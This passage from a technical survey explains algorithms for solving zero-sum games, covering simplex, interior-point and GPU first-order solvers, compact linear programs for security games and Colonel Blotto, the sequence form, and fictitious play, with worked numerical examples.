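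Von Stengel found a related flaw in the standard proof of duality from the minimax theorem. That proof fills Dantzig's gap with an assumption strong enough to prove duality directly, so the minimax theorem is unnecessary. He extended Dantzig's game by one row, so that every equilibrium strategy gives either an optimal solution or a proof that none exists.

An algorithm that solved arbitrary zero-sum games much faster than linear programs would therefore speed up linear programming as well.

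### The simplex method

The simplex method walks from corner to corner of the region that satisfies the constraints, improving the goal as it goes. It is easiest to follow on a rescaled version of the defender's program. Divide the defender's probabilities by w to get weights q, which add up to 1/w. Minimizing w is then the same as maximizing the sum of the weights:

maximize q_A + q_B + q_C subject to 6q_B + 6q_C ≤ 1, 4q_A + 4q_C ≤ 1, 3q_A + 3q_B ≤ 1 and q ≥ 0.

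This requires the game to have a positive value. Adding a large enough constant to every payoff ensures that without changing the equilibrium strategies. The method starts with all weights at zero. Each step, called a pivot, raises one weight until a constraint stops it, adjusting the others as needed.

| Pivot | Weight raised | Constraint that stops it | Guard probabilities for A, B, C | Worst-case loss |
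|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q_A | attack on B | 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 2 | q_B | attack on C | 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 3 |
| 3 | q_C | attack on A | 5/9, 3/9, 1/9 | 8/3 |

The variables s_A, s_B and s_C are the unused room in the three constraints. After the third pivot, the sum of the weights equals 3/8 − s_A/12 − s_B/8 − s_C/6. Unused room cannot be negative, so the sum cannot exceed 3/8, and the method stops. The coefficients 1/12, 1/8 and 1/6 are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, the same ratio as the probabilities in the attacker's equilibrium strategy. One run of the solver therefore gives both players' strategies.

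To choose which weight to increase next, a solver may check every column, which takes about as much work as one matrix-vector product. It also has to update a factorization of a matrix with one row per constraint. With m constraints, a corner of the feasible region has at most m positive weights. A defender with 10 guards and 40 targets therefore has an equilibrium strategy that uses at most 40 plans, though the solver may have to check all the others to find it.

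The number of pivots is harder to predict. In the worst case, the standard rules for choosing the next corner take exponentially many. For decades, no one knew whether a better rule could always keep the number polynomial. Such a rule would need a path of polynomial length between any two corners, and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that one always exists. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes the disproof that OpenAI released on November 24, 2026. In some families of linear programs, even the shortest path along the edges grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the program.

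The result matters little for solving games in practice. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, puts the smallest counterexample in dimension 10^(10^19). Solvers also perturb the bounds or the objective slightly, so they do not follow edges exactly. Huiberts cites a proof in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with perturbed bounds.

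Smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's speed by adding a little random noise to the data. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it in 2001 to prove a running time bound proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables, n constraints and noise of standard deviation σ. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered the bound on the number of pivots to about σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) log(n)^(7/4), and no simplex method can have a much better dependence on σ. Since n appears only inside a logarithm, extra constraints add few pivots, though each pivot takes more work.

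### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method moves through the inside of the region instead of along its edges. Each iteration solves a system of linear equations to find the next direction. For a dense matrix with m ≤ n, setting up the system takes roughly m²n multiplications and solving it takes m³/3. The total per iteration is about 16 million for 40 attacks and 9,880 plans, and about 1.3 trillion for a 9,880 × 9,880 matrix. Because m²n grows with the square of the smaller dimension but only linearly with the larger, a game with few attacks stays manageable even with many plans.

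The best proven bound on the number of iterations is proportional to √n × L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down the data. *ArcLP* (2026) describes a Matlab program that achieves this bound. In practice, a few dozen iterations are usually enough.

The simplex method and interior-point methods can return different equilibria. If C is worth exactly 2.4 in the three-target game, the attacker's equilibrium strategies form a line. The simplex method returns one end of this line, while an interior-point method approaches a point between the two ends. A strategy at either end takes less space to store.

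The fastest algorithms in theory combine interior-point methods with fast matrix multiplication. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, solve a linear program with n variables in time of about

n^ω + n^(2.5 − α/2) + n^(2 + 1/6),

times a logarithm that depends on the accuracy. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The number α measures how wide a second matrix can be, with n^α columns, before the multiplication takes noticeably more than n² operations.

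In 2018, ω was about 2.37 and α about 0.31, so the first term was the largest. OpenAI lowered ω to 2.25 in October 2026, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026). The next month OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). With α still at 0.31, the second term is now the largest, at about n^2.35. The bound reaches n^2.25 only if α rises to 0.5. These algorithms have enormous hidden constants, so solvers do not use them.

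Games with few attacks and many plans have better running-time bounds. The *Tutorial on the Robust Interior Point Method* (2021) cites an algorithm that solves tall dense linear programs, which have far more constraints than variables, in nearly linear time. For such a game, this is close to the time needed to read the payoff matrix.

All these bounds grow with the number of digits in the payoffs or in the required accuracy. Along with the Hirsch result, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one whose number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. Since every zero-sum game can be written as a linear program, an exact equilibrium can now be found in a number of operations polynomial in the numbers of the two players' strategies.

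### First-order solvers and GPUs

The matrix factorizations in simplex and interior-point methods can take too much time and memory when a linear program is very large. PDLP, a solver from 2021, instead uses only matrix-vector products and projections, which move a point to the nearest one that satisfies simple constraints.

PDLP solves a linear program by treating it as a zero-sum game between the variables and the constraint multipliers, as *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) sets out. Applied directly to a payoff matrix, one iteration of the underlying method, called primal-dual hybrid gradient, has two steps:

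1. Compute the loss of every plan against the current attack strategy, shift probability toward the plans that lose less, and project the result back to a probability distribution.
2. Extrapolate the defender's change by taking twice the new strategy minus the old one. Compute the payoff of every attack against this point, shift probability toward the better attacks, and project again.

The extrapolation keeps the players from circling around the equilibrium. The two steps take two matrix-vector products. The method resembles learning by repeated play, which a later section covers. PDLP adds restarts and adjusts its step sizes, but according to *Reinforcement Learning to Accelerate Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient for Linear Programming* (2026), the basic method can still need many iterations to reach high accuracy.

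Matrix-vector products run well on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Complexity theory gives a reason to expect approximate methods to benefit more from such hardware than exact ones. Fortnow and colleagues prove that computing the exact value of a game from its matrix is P-complete, meaning that every problem solvable in polynomial time reduces to it. Computer scientists take this as evidence that parallel computation cannot make the problem dramatically faster to solve. But parallel algorithms can find approximate strategies efficiently.

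Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *D-PDLP*, spread the computation over eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three of their largest test problems were:

| Linear program | Variables | Constraints | Nonzero entries | One GPU | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow | 127,500,100 | 1,775,100 | 257,500,100 | 9,173 s | 1,732 s |
| Matching for study design | 10,000,000 | 5,500,135 | 690,000,000 | 377 s | 61 s |
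| zib03, a standard test problem | 29,128,799 | 19,731,970 | 104,422,573 | 812 s | 245 s |

They solved the flow problem to a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and the other two to 10⁻⁶. On problems with fewer than a million nonzero entries, eight GPUs were slower than one because exchanging data between them took too long.

These matrices are sparse, unlike most payoff matrices. The flow problem has about two nonzero entries per variable. In the game with 10 guards and 40 targets, each plan leaves 30 targets open, so three quarters of the entries are nonzero. The matrix therefore has about 25 billion nonzero entries, 37 times as many as the largest of these tests.

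*H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) extends the approach to detect programs that have no optimal solution. This is unnecessary for games, because their programs always have one.

Each step of Fasoulakis and colleagues' method solves a linear program that includes only strategies close to a best response, then moves toward its solution. These programs are much smaller on average than the full one. In experiments with thousands of strategies per player, the method's running time was comparable to that of a standard first-order method and often shorter.

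### Memory for the full matrix

Storing the matrix takes eight bytes per entry at standard precision:

| Game | Matrix | Memory | 80 GB GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 guards against 3 attacks on 40 targets | 9,880 × 9,880 | 0.78 GB | 1 |
| 10 guards against 1 attack on 40 targets | 40 × 847,660,528 | 271 GB | 4 |
| Blotto with 20 troops and 10 battlefields | 10,015,005 × 10,015,005 | 802 TB | about 10,000 |

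A laptop can hold the first matrix, and the second would fit in the machine that Li and colleagues used. At the memory speed they assume, 3,350 gigabytes per second per GPU, four GPUs would need about 0.02 seconds to read the second matrix once, so ten thousand iterations with two products each would take at least seven minutes. An eleventh guard raises the size to 740 GB, more than the 640 GB that all eight GPUs hold together.

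Smaller number formats reduce memory use only by a constant factor. If the Blotto payoff is battlefields won minus battlefields lost, one byte per entry is enough, which reduces the matrix to 100 TB. A first-order solver could instead recompute each entry when needed, without storing the matrix, and the strategies take only 80 MB per player. But each matrix-vector product would then require computing 10¹⁴ entries, which takes 28 hours at a billion entries per second.

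### Games described by a rule

Although the Blotto matrix is enormous, a few lines of code can compute any of its entries. As noted in the first section, computing the exact value of a game given by a small circuit is complete for exponential time, so every problem solvable in exponential time translates into such a game. The proof by Fortnow and colleagues first turns a logic circuit into a game whose matrix is written out in full. The column player has two columns for each wire, one for the claim that the wire carries a 1 and one for the claim that it carries a 0. The rows let the row player exploit a column player who weights the wires unequally or makes claims that break a logic gate's rule. The column player can guarantee at least 0 exactly when the circuit outputs "true". If a short description generates an exponentially large circuit, an equally short one generates the corresponding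 game.

Approximating the value to within a fixed margin is easier but still hard, and is complete for the promise version of the class S₂ᵖ. A problem is in S₂ᵖ if a polynomial-time judge can decide it from arguments submitted by two rival advocates. If the answer is yes, the first advocate has an argument that wins against anything the second submits, and if the answer is no, the second has such an argument against the first. In the promise version, the judge only has to be right on inputs that meet a stated condition, which for games is that the value lies clearly above or clearly below some threshold.

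Approximating the game's value is in this class because both players have the short near-optimal strategies described in the first section. Each advocate submits a short list of pure strategies for one player. The judge averages the payoffs over all pairs of strategies from the two lists and compares the average with the threshold. If the game's value is clearly above the threshold, the maximizing player has a list whose average payoff is above it against every list the other advocate can submit.

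Even approximating the value of a game is hard in general. Suppose one player picks true or false for each variable in a logical formula and receives 1 if the formula comes out true and 0 otherwise, whatever the opponent does. The value of this game is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and 0 if it cannot. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the value of every such game could therefore decide whether any given formula can be satisfied. This would prove P = NP, which almost all computer scientists expect to be false.

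Approximating the value to within a percentage is harder still, because it requires distinguishing a value of exactly zero from one that is positive but exponentially small.

These results rule out a polynomial-time procedure that turns every circuit into an equivalent linear program of polynomial size. With such a procedure, a standard solver could find the exact value in polynomial time, which is impossible.

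## Smaller linear programs for games with structure

Most games that people want to solve have more structure than a game given by an arbitrary circuit, which can assign any payoff to any pair of pure strategies. In a security game, the attacker's gain depends only on which target is attacked and whether it is guarded, and in Colonel Blotto the payoff is a sum over battlefields. In such games, a solver can replace the distribution over pure strategies with the probabilities of their parts, such as the probability that each target is guarded. This gives a compact linear program, whose size does not grow with the number of pure strategies. It can have a few dozen variables where the full program has millions or billions.

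### Guarding probabilities instead of plans

Suppose a defender has k guards for n targets. Write w_i for the worth of target i and x_i for the total probability of all plans that cover it. An attack on target i earns w_i(1 − x_i) on average, whatever other targets those plans cover. The probabilities x_1, …, x_n are the marginals of the defender's mixed strategy, and two mixed strategies with the same marginals do equally well against every attack. The solver can therefore look for the best marginals directly:

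minimize v subject to w_i(1 − x_i) ≤ v for every target i, Σ x_i ≤ k and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1.

With 10 guards and 40 targets, this program has 41 variables, while the payoff matrix has 847,660,528 columns.

In the three-target game, with worths 6, 4 and 3 and one guard, the first constraint is 6(1 − x_A) ≤ v, or x_A ≥ 1 − v/6. In general, to hold the loss to v, the guards must cover each target worth more than v with probability at least 1 − v/w_i and need not cover the others. The solution is the smallest v for which these minimum probabilities add up to no more than k. In this game that is v = 8/3, where the probabilities are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which add up to 1. If C is worth only 1, its probability is zero for any v above 1, and the other two add up to 1 at v = 2.4. Unlike solving the indifference equations in the first section, this calculation doesn't require guessing the supports.

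With a second guard, the probabilities have to add up to 2. This gives v = 4/3 and marginals of 7/9, 6/9 and 5/9.

The same idea works for an attacker who hits several targets at once. Emadi and Bhattacharya describe such an attacker by the probability α_i of hitting each target, where the probabilities add up to the number of attacks. The defender's best response is to cover the k targets with the largest products α_i w_i, so the attacker is guaranteed the sum of the n − k smallest products. They prove that the products at an equilibrium are in the same order as the worths w_i. The attacker can therefore maximize the sum of the products over the n − k least valuable targets, which is a linear program with n variables. For 3 guards against 3 attacks on 40 targets, this program has 40 variables and replaces a matrix with 97,614,400 entries.

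In the three-target game with one guard, a second attack doubles the value to 16/3 and doubles the attack probabilities to 4/9, 6/9 and 8/9. With a third attack, the attacker hits all three targets, the defender guards A, and the loss is 7. The value does not triple because C would need an attack probability of 12/9.

### From marginals back to plans

A defender cannot post 7/9 of a guard at A, so the solver still has to find a mixed strategy with the right marginals. When any guard can go anywhere, the solver can lay the targets end to end on a line, each as long as its marginal. In the example with two guards, A runs from 0 to 7/9, B from 7/9 to 13/9 and C from 13/9 to 2. The defender then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and guards the targets at the points u and u + 1. No target is longer than 1, so the two guards are never at the same one.

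The guards cover A and B if u is below 4/9, A and C if u is between 4/9 and 7/9, and B and C if u is above 7/9. These three plans have probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. A has a guard in the first two, so it is covered with probability 4/9 + 3/9 = 7/9. The plan changes only when one of the points crosses from one target into the next, so n targets give at most n different plans.

Guards often cannot cover every combination of targets, however. Suppose a single patrol can cover either A and B together or C alone. The right constraints are then x_A = x_B and x_A + x_C = 1. The optimal patrol covers A and B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and the value is 2. Because the patrol never covers more than two targets, a modeler might mistakenly reuse the program for two guards, which gives a value of 4/3. That solution covers A with probability 7/9 and C with probability 5/9, which no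 mixed strategy can achieve because the patrol cannot cover A and C at once.

Under any rules, the feasible marginals form a polytope whose corners are the allowed plans. To write a point of this polytope as a mixture of plans, we pick a corner of the smallest face containing the point and extend the line from that corner through the point until it leaves the polytope. The point is a mixture of the corner and the exit point, which lies on a face of lower dimension. We then repeat the step for the exit point. Since the dimension falls each time, at most n + 1 plans are needed.

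### Equilibria are as hard to compute as best responses

The patrol example needs two equations, but some rules give a polytope with exponentially many inequalities. Xu shows that the solver does not need to list them. The difficulty of solving the game depends on how hard it is to compute the defender's best response. Against a given attack strategy, covering target i saves the defender w_i times the probability of an attack there, and the best response is the allowed plan that saves the most in total.

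Xu's theorem covers zero-sum security games that share the same rules about which plans the defender can use but can have different payoffs. A polynomial-time algorithm exists for solving all of these games if and only if one exists for computing the defender's best response to any attack strategy.

Deriving equilibria from best responses starts with the attacker's linear program. Write y_i for the probability of an attack on target i and r for the most that any plan can save:

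maximize Σ w_i y_i − r subject to r ≥ Σ w_i y_i (summed over the targets in the plan) for every allowed plan, Σ y_i = 1 and y_i ≥ 0.

The program has only n + 1 variables but one constraint for every plan. The ellipsoid method can solve it without a list of its constraints. The method needs only a separation oracle, a procedure that either confirms that a candidate solution satisfies all constraints or returns a constraint that it violates. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution and tests its center. If the center violates a constraint, the method cuts away the half on the wrong side and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of rounds is polynomial in the number of variables and the number of digits in the data, however many constraints there are.

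A best-response oracle can serve as the separation oracle. In the game with two guards, suppose the candidate attacks each target with probability 1/3 and has r = 3. The best response covers A and B and saves 6/3 + 4/3 = 10/3, which is more than 3, so the candidate violates the constraint for this plan. If the best plan saved at most r, every constraint would hold.

The ellipsoid run also yields the defender's strategy. The oracle has returned only polynomially many plans, and a linear program restricted to those plans has the same value as the full one. The dual of the restricted program gives the probability of each plan. In practice, solvers usually replace the ellipsoid method with column generation, which adds best responses to a small linear program one at a time (see the section on double oracle).

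For the reverse direction, suppose an algorithm solves every game under the given rules. Xu first uses it to test whether the defender can cover each target i with at least a chosen probability x_i. The test is a game in which the defender earns 1/x_i for stopping an attack on target i and 0 for failing to. (If x_i is 0, the payoffs are 2 and 1.) A strategy that covers every target with exactly these probabilities earns 1 against any attack, so the value of the game is at least 1 if and only if some strategy covers every target at least that often. With the patrol that covers either A and B or C, the probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) pass, since choosing each option half the time at random earns 1. The probabilities (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) fail, because the value is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

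A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turns a polynomial-time test of this kind into a polynomial-time algorithm for maximizing any linear function over the points that pass the test. Because the savings in the best-response problem are never negative, the maximum does not rise when we also allow points that cover some targets less often than a real plan would. Xu adds a tiny bonus for each covered target to ensure that the maximum is at a real plan.

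The theorem makes it possible to sort security games by a well-studied kind of problem:

| What the defender can do | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover any k targets | Pick the k largest savings | Polynomial |
| Send each guard to certain targets only | Maximum-weight bipartite matching | Polynomial |
| Move patrol boats between places over time | Minimum-cost flow | Polynomial |
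| Give each guard a pair of targets from a list | Weighted 2-cover | Polynomial |
| Give each guard a set of three targets from a list | 3-cover | NP-hard |
| Place guards at junctions to cover all adjoining streets | Vertex coverage | NP-hard |
| Assign passengers to screening teams that share equipment | Packing | NP-hard |

Scheduling air marshals is easy if each marshal covers one round trip, which is a pair of flights, but NP-hard if a tour can include three flights. To see why, suppose each tour has three flights, there are three times as many flights as marshals, and each flight is worth 1. The value of the game is then 0 exactly when the marshals can cover every flight at once, which requires that no flight is covered twice. Deciding whether a list of three-flight tours allows this is a standard NP-complete problem.

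A particular game can be easy to solve even when finding a best response is hard. Suppose a street worth 1 joins every pair of 10 junctions, and each of 3 guards covers all the streets that meet at one junction. Finding the best response to an arbitrary attack strategy is NP-hard for games of this kind. But by symmetry, placing the guards at 3 different junctions chosen uniformly at random is an equilibrium strategy, and it covers each street with probability 8/15. Xu's theorem does not apply to this game alone because its payoffs are fixed.

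Approximation is less settled. If an algorithm can find a best response to within any chosen error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, no-regret learning can turn it into an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria. Xu left open whether the reverse holds.

### Colonel Blotto from the ellipsoid method to a flow

In Colonel Blotto, both players have a huge number of pure strategies, and the payoff on a battlefield depends on how many troops each side sends there. The marginals must therefore give the probability of each number of troops on each battlefield. A player with 20 troops and 10 battlefields has 10 × 21 = 210 marginals, compared with 10,015,005 pure strategies. The expected payoff is the sum, over battlefields and pairs of troop numbers, of that pair's payoff on that battlefield times the two players' marginals.

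Determining which marginals are feasible is harder. The probabilities for each battlefield must add up to 1, and the average numbers of troops must add up to the player's total, but these conditions are not sufficient. Suppose a player with 2 troops wants to send 0 or 2 to the first battlefield with equal probability and always 1 to the second. The average total is 2, but every split would use either 1 troop or 3.

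Ahmadinejad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016), in *From Duels to Battlefields*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for Colonel Blotto. Their linear program has the marginals as variables and exponentially many constraints, some to make the marginals feasible and the rest to guarantee a payoff against each of the opponent's pure strategies. They check both kinds with the same dynamic program. Given a weight for each number of troops on each battlefield, it finds the split with the smallest total weight. It works through the battlefields in order, and for each number of troops used so far it keeps only the partial split with the smallest total. With 20 troops and 10 battlefields, this takes about 2,300 additions.

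To check the payoff constraints, the algorithm runs the dynamic program once to find the opponent's best response. To check that marginals are feasible, it searches for a plane that separates them from every pure strategy. That search is a linear program with one constraint per pure strategy, so the algorithm solves it with a separate run of the ellipsoid method. Finally, the algorithm splits the resulting marginals into at most 211 pure strategies.

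Their theorem gives no exponent for the running time. In *Faster and Simpler Algorithm for Optimal Strategies of Blotto Game*, Behnezhad, Dehghani and colleagues (2016) put the running time at O(N¹²K⁴) for N troops and K battlefields. For N = 20 and K = 10, that is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps before constant factors, which would take about 1,300 years at a billion steps per second.

Behnezhad and colleagues made the problem practical by adding variables. Their layered graph has a node for each pair of a battlefield and a number of troops used so far. An edge to the next layer represents the number of troops sent to the next battlefield. Every path from the start, with no troops used, to the end, with all troops used, is one pure strategy. A mixed strategy is one unit of flow through the graph, with each path carrying the probability of its strategy.

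A flow must send one unit from the start to the end, with no negative amount on any edge and with inflow equal to outflow at every other node. These constraints rule out the infeasible example above, because a player who has sent 2 troops to the first battlefield is at a node with no edge for sending another.

Any flow that meets the constraints comes from some mixed strategy. To find one, we trace a path that carries flow, give its pure strategy a probability equal to the smallest flow on any of its edges, subtract that amount along the path, and repeat until no flow is left. Each round empties at least one edge, so the number of pure strategies used is at most the number of edges.

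Different mixed strategies can have the same flow. Suppose a player with 8 troops and 4 battlefields chooses (2, 2, 2, 2) or (4, 0, 4, 0) with equal probability. Choosing (2, 2, 4, 0) or (4, 0, 2, 2) with equal probability gives the same flow, because all four splits put 4 troops on the first two battlefields. When payoffs add up over battlefields, the two mixed strategies have the same expected payoff against any opponent.

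The program also has to limit the opponent's best response, which is the path with the highest total payoff through the opponent's own graph. Write W_k(t) for the opponent's expected payoff from sending t troops to battlefield k, which is linear in the first player's marginals. A variable D_k(i) stands for the most the opponent can earn on the first k battlefields with i troops:

D_k(i) ≥ D_{k−1}(j) + W_k(i − j) for all j ≤ i, with D_0 = 0.

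Minimizing the value of D at the end of the graph gives the first player's equilibrium strategy. The inequalities encode the dynamic program, so the solver needs no oracle. The program has on the order of N²K variables and constraints. With 20 troops per player and 10 battlefields, it has just under 3,000 variables.

Behnezhad and colleagues solved it with the simplex method on a dual-core machine with 8 gigabytes of memory. The table shows some of their results, along with the number of pure strategies of the player with more troops. The constraint counts exclude nonnegativity constraints.

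| Battlefields | Troops | Pure strategies | Constraints | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 and 20 | 10 million | 3,595 | 3.6 s |
| 10 | 30 and 30 | 212 million | 7,320 | 31 s |
| 15 | 30 and 30 | 115 billion | 10,265 | 2 min 21 s |
| 20 | 20 and 20 | 69 billion | 6,535 | 46 s |
| 20 | 20 and 30 | 19 trillion | 12,055 | 39 s |
| 20 | 30 and 30 | 19 trillion | 13,210 | 9 min 13 s |

The full payoff matrix for the first game would take up 802 terabytes. The number of constraints is a poor predictor of running time. The last game has only 10% more constraints than the one above it but took 14 times as long to solve. With 20 battlefields, every game between equal armies was slow for its size.

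Behnezhad and colleagues also argue that no linear program for the game can be smaller by more than a constant factor. The extension complexity of a polytope is the smallest number of inequalities in any linear program that describes it, even with extra variables, and they put it at order N²K here. Their proof uses a table with a row for each edge of the graph, a column for each pure strategy and a 1 wherever the strategy uses the edge. By a theorem of Mihalis Yannakakis, if a program has r inequalities, then r rectangles containing no 0s can cover all the 1s. No strategy can use two edges that each send more than half of the troops to one battlefield, so no such rectangle can include the rows of two of these edges. There are about KN²/8 such edges, so r is at least that large.

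This argument concerns constraints on the edges, so it applies to programs that describe the flow. It does not rule out a smaller program for the marginals alone, which contain less information than the flow but are enough to determine the payoffs. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) describes the size of the graph as a possible bottleneck for learning methods too. Later sections cover these methods.

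The program grows quickly if players have several kinds of resources, such as money and staff. With c kinds, its size is of order N^(2c)K. With 10 battlefields and 20 units of each resource, the graph has 2,310 edges for one resource and 533,610 for two.

*Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (Kaźmierowski, 2025) extends the method to players who pay for the troops they use. Such a game is not zero-sum, because one player's costs do not benefit the other. But adding each player's costs to the opponent's payoff makes it zero-sum without changing the equilibria, since no player can influence the opponent's costs. Adding one battlefield then turns it into an ordinary Blotto game.

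Most games that are not zero-sum cannot be converted like this. With two battlefields, a split is determined by the number of troops sent to the first, so a Blotto game with m − 1 troops against n − 1 can reproduce any m × n game. If each player has a separate payoff table, finding an equilibrium is therefore as hard as in general two-player games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) proves that the problem remains this hard for two battlefields even when extra troops never hurt the player who sends them and each payoff changes at most three times as the player adds troops.

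### Game trees and the sequence form

Games with several moves have a compact linear program based on the sequence form, which Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed in the 1990s. The sequence form gives each player one variable, called a realization weight, for every sequence of that player's own moves. The weight is the product of the probabilities of those moves. The probability of reaching an ending is then the product of the two players' realization weights and the probabilities of any chance events on the way there.

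Realization weights obey constraints much like those of a flow. The empty sequence, before the player has moved, has weight 1. At each decision point, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. The expected payoff is linear in each player's weights. Writing x for the first player's weights, the linear program is:

maximize q₀ subject to Ex = e, x ≥ 0 and Fᵀq ≤ Aᵀx.

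The equations Ex = e are the first player's flow constraints, and F contains the corresponding constraints for the opponent. The matrix A holds the payoff for each pair of sequences that leads to an ending, multiplied by the probability of the chance events. The variable q has one entry for each of the opponent's decision points and an entry q₀ for the start. Like D in the Blotto program, each entry bounds what the first player can still expect if the opponent makes the best choices from there on.

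In the second section's game with three moves, three replies and three more moves, the player has 59,049 pure strategies and the opponent has 27, so the matrix has about 1.6 million entries. In the sequence form, the player has 1 + 3 + 27 = 31 weights, and the linear program has 35 variables and 21 constraints. In the poker game with 169 starting hands, each player has 339 weights instead of 2¹⁶⁹ pure strategies.

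Turning the weights into a strategy to play is easier than in Blotto. At each decision point, the probability of a move is the weight of the sequence ending in that move divided by the weight of the sequence that led to the decision point. This requires perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier. Without it, two different sequences could lead to the same decision point, and computing the strategy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in general.

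The sequence form grows in proportion to the game tree, so it does not help when the tree is too large, as in chess. It would also be a poor choice for Blotto. If a player assigns 20 troops to 10 battlefields, one battlefield at a time, the tree has 10,015,005 endings. The layered graph is smaller because it merges all branches that have used the same number of troops. This works because payoffs on the remaining battlefields do not depend on how the player divided the earlier troops.

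### Where compact programs fail

All these programs require expected payoffs to depend only on the probability with which each part is chosen. Network interdiction breaks this condition. Suppose a smuggler's route has two road segments and police stop the smuggler if either segment has a checkpoint. If each segment has a checkpoint half the time, the chance of a stop is 1/2 when the police always set up both checkpoints or neither, and 1 when they always set up exactly one. Xu leaves such games out of his theorem for this reason, and notes that they belong to a class of games that takes exponential time to solve in general.

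The same happens in Blotto when only a majority of battlefields counts. Suppose the player with 8 troops from the flow example faces an opponent who sends one troop to each of the four battlefields. One mixed strategy plays (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 4, 0) with equal probability, winning four battlefields with the first split and two with the second. Another plays (2, 2, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 2, 2) with equal probability, winning three with either split. Both strategies win three battlefields on average, but the first wins a majority only half the time and the second always does. When the payoff is the probability of winning more than a given share of the battlefields' total weight, the ellipsoid method can solve the game in exponential time, according to *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (2019). The paper also proves that a more general version of the game is complete for exponential time.

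A solver can sometimes restore linear payoffs by tracking larger parts. If hitting two targets together does extra damage, the solver can use a marginal for every pair of targets, which is 780 pairs for 40 targets. But an attacker who makes k attacks at once then has to find the k targets whose pairs have the largest total weight. This is the densest-k-subgraph problem, which is NP-hard, so the best response is no longer easy to compute when k is large.

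An easy best response does not guarantee a small linear program either. Ahmadinejad and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two games. One is the ranking duel, in which two search engines each order the same m pages, and the one that puts the page a user wants higher wins that user. Ten pages have 3,628,800 orderings but only 100 marginals, one for each pairing of a page with a position. The marginals are feasible whenever each page's probabilities and each position's probabilities add up to 1, so a compact linear program solves the game.

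In the matching duel, two matchmaking sites each divide the same people into pairs, and a site wins a person by offering the better partner. The marginals are the probabilities of the possible pairs, and each person's probabilities must add up to 1. With three people, giving every pair probability 1/2 would satisfy this, but only one pair can form at a time, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Every group with an odd number of people adds a similar constraint, and there are exponentially many such groups. Thomas Rothvoss proved in 2014 that no linear program of polynomial size can describe these matchings, even with extra variables.

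The matching duel can still be solved in polynomial time. A player's best response is a maximum-weight matching, which a standard algorithm finds quickly. Ahmadinejad and colleagues use that algorithm as the separation oracle for the ellipsoid method.

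## Learning dynamics: step cost and number of steps

Learning dynamics can find an equilibrium by simulating repeated play. In each round, each player adjusts their strategy to what the opponent has done so far, and the averages of the players' strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium. These methods use little memory and do little work per round, but they can need very many rounds.

### Fictitious play

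George Brown proposed the oldest of these methods, fictitious play, around 1950. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. A program can do this by keeping, for each pure strategy, a running total of what that strategy would have earned or lost against all the opponent's choices so far. The attacker picks the strategy with the highest total, and the defender picks the one with the lowest.

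In the three-target game, suppose both sides start at A and break ties alphabetically. The table gives the totals for A, B and C after each round.

| Round | Attack | Guard | Attack totals | Guard totals | Exploitability of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0, 4, 3 | 0, 6, 6 | 4 |
| 2 | B | A | 0, 8, 6 | 4, 6, 10 | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 0, 12, 9 | 8, 6, 14 | 2 |
| 4 | B | B | 6, 12, 12 | 12, 6, 18 | 1.5 |
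| 5 | B | B | 12, 12, 15 | 16, 6, 22 | 1.8 |
| 6 | C | B | 18, 12, 18 | 19, 9, 22 | 1.5 |

After round 1, for example, the attacker has seen one guard at A. An attack on B would have earned 4 against that guard, more than any other attack, so the attacker chooses B next. The exploitability of the average strategies is the highest attack total minus the lowest guard total, divided by the number of rounds, so the program can monitor it with very little extra computation.

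After ten rounds the exploitability is 1.1. The attacker has hit A five times, B four times and C once, and the guard has stood five times each at A and B. These average strategies are still far from the equilibrium, where the attacker hits C most often and the defender sometimes guards it.

Each player adds only one pure strategy per round, so an update reads one column and one row of the payoff matrix, which is m + n entries, compared with m × n for a full matrix-vector product. Storing the running payoff totals also takes only m + n numbers. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) point out in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that there is no step size to tune.

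### Multiplicative weights and regret matching

Fictitious play is predictable, so a defender who knew that the attacker used it could guard the next target every time, and the attacker would earn nothing. Yet some fixed attack would have earned at least 8/3 per round on average, because no mix of guard posts holds the best attack below 8/3, the value of the game. The attacker's regret, how much more the best fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight, would therefore grow by at least 8/3 per round on average.

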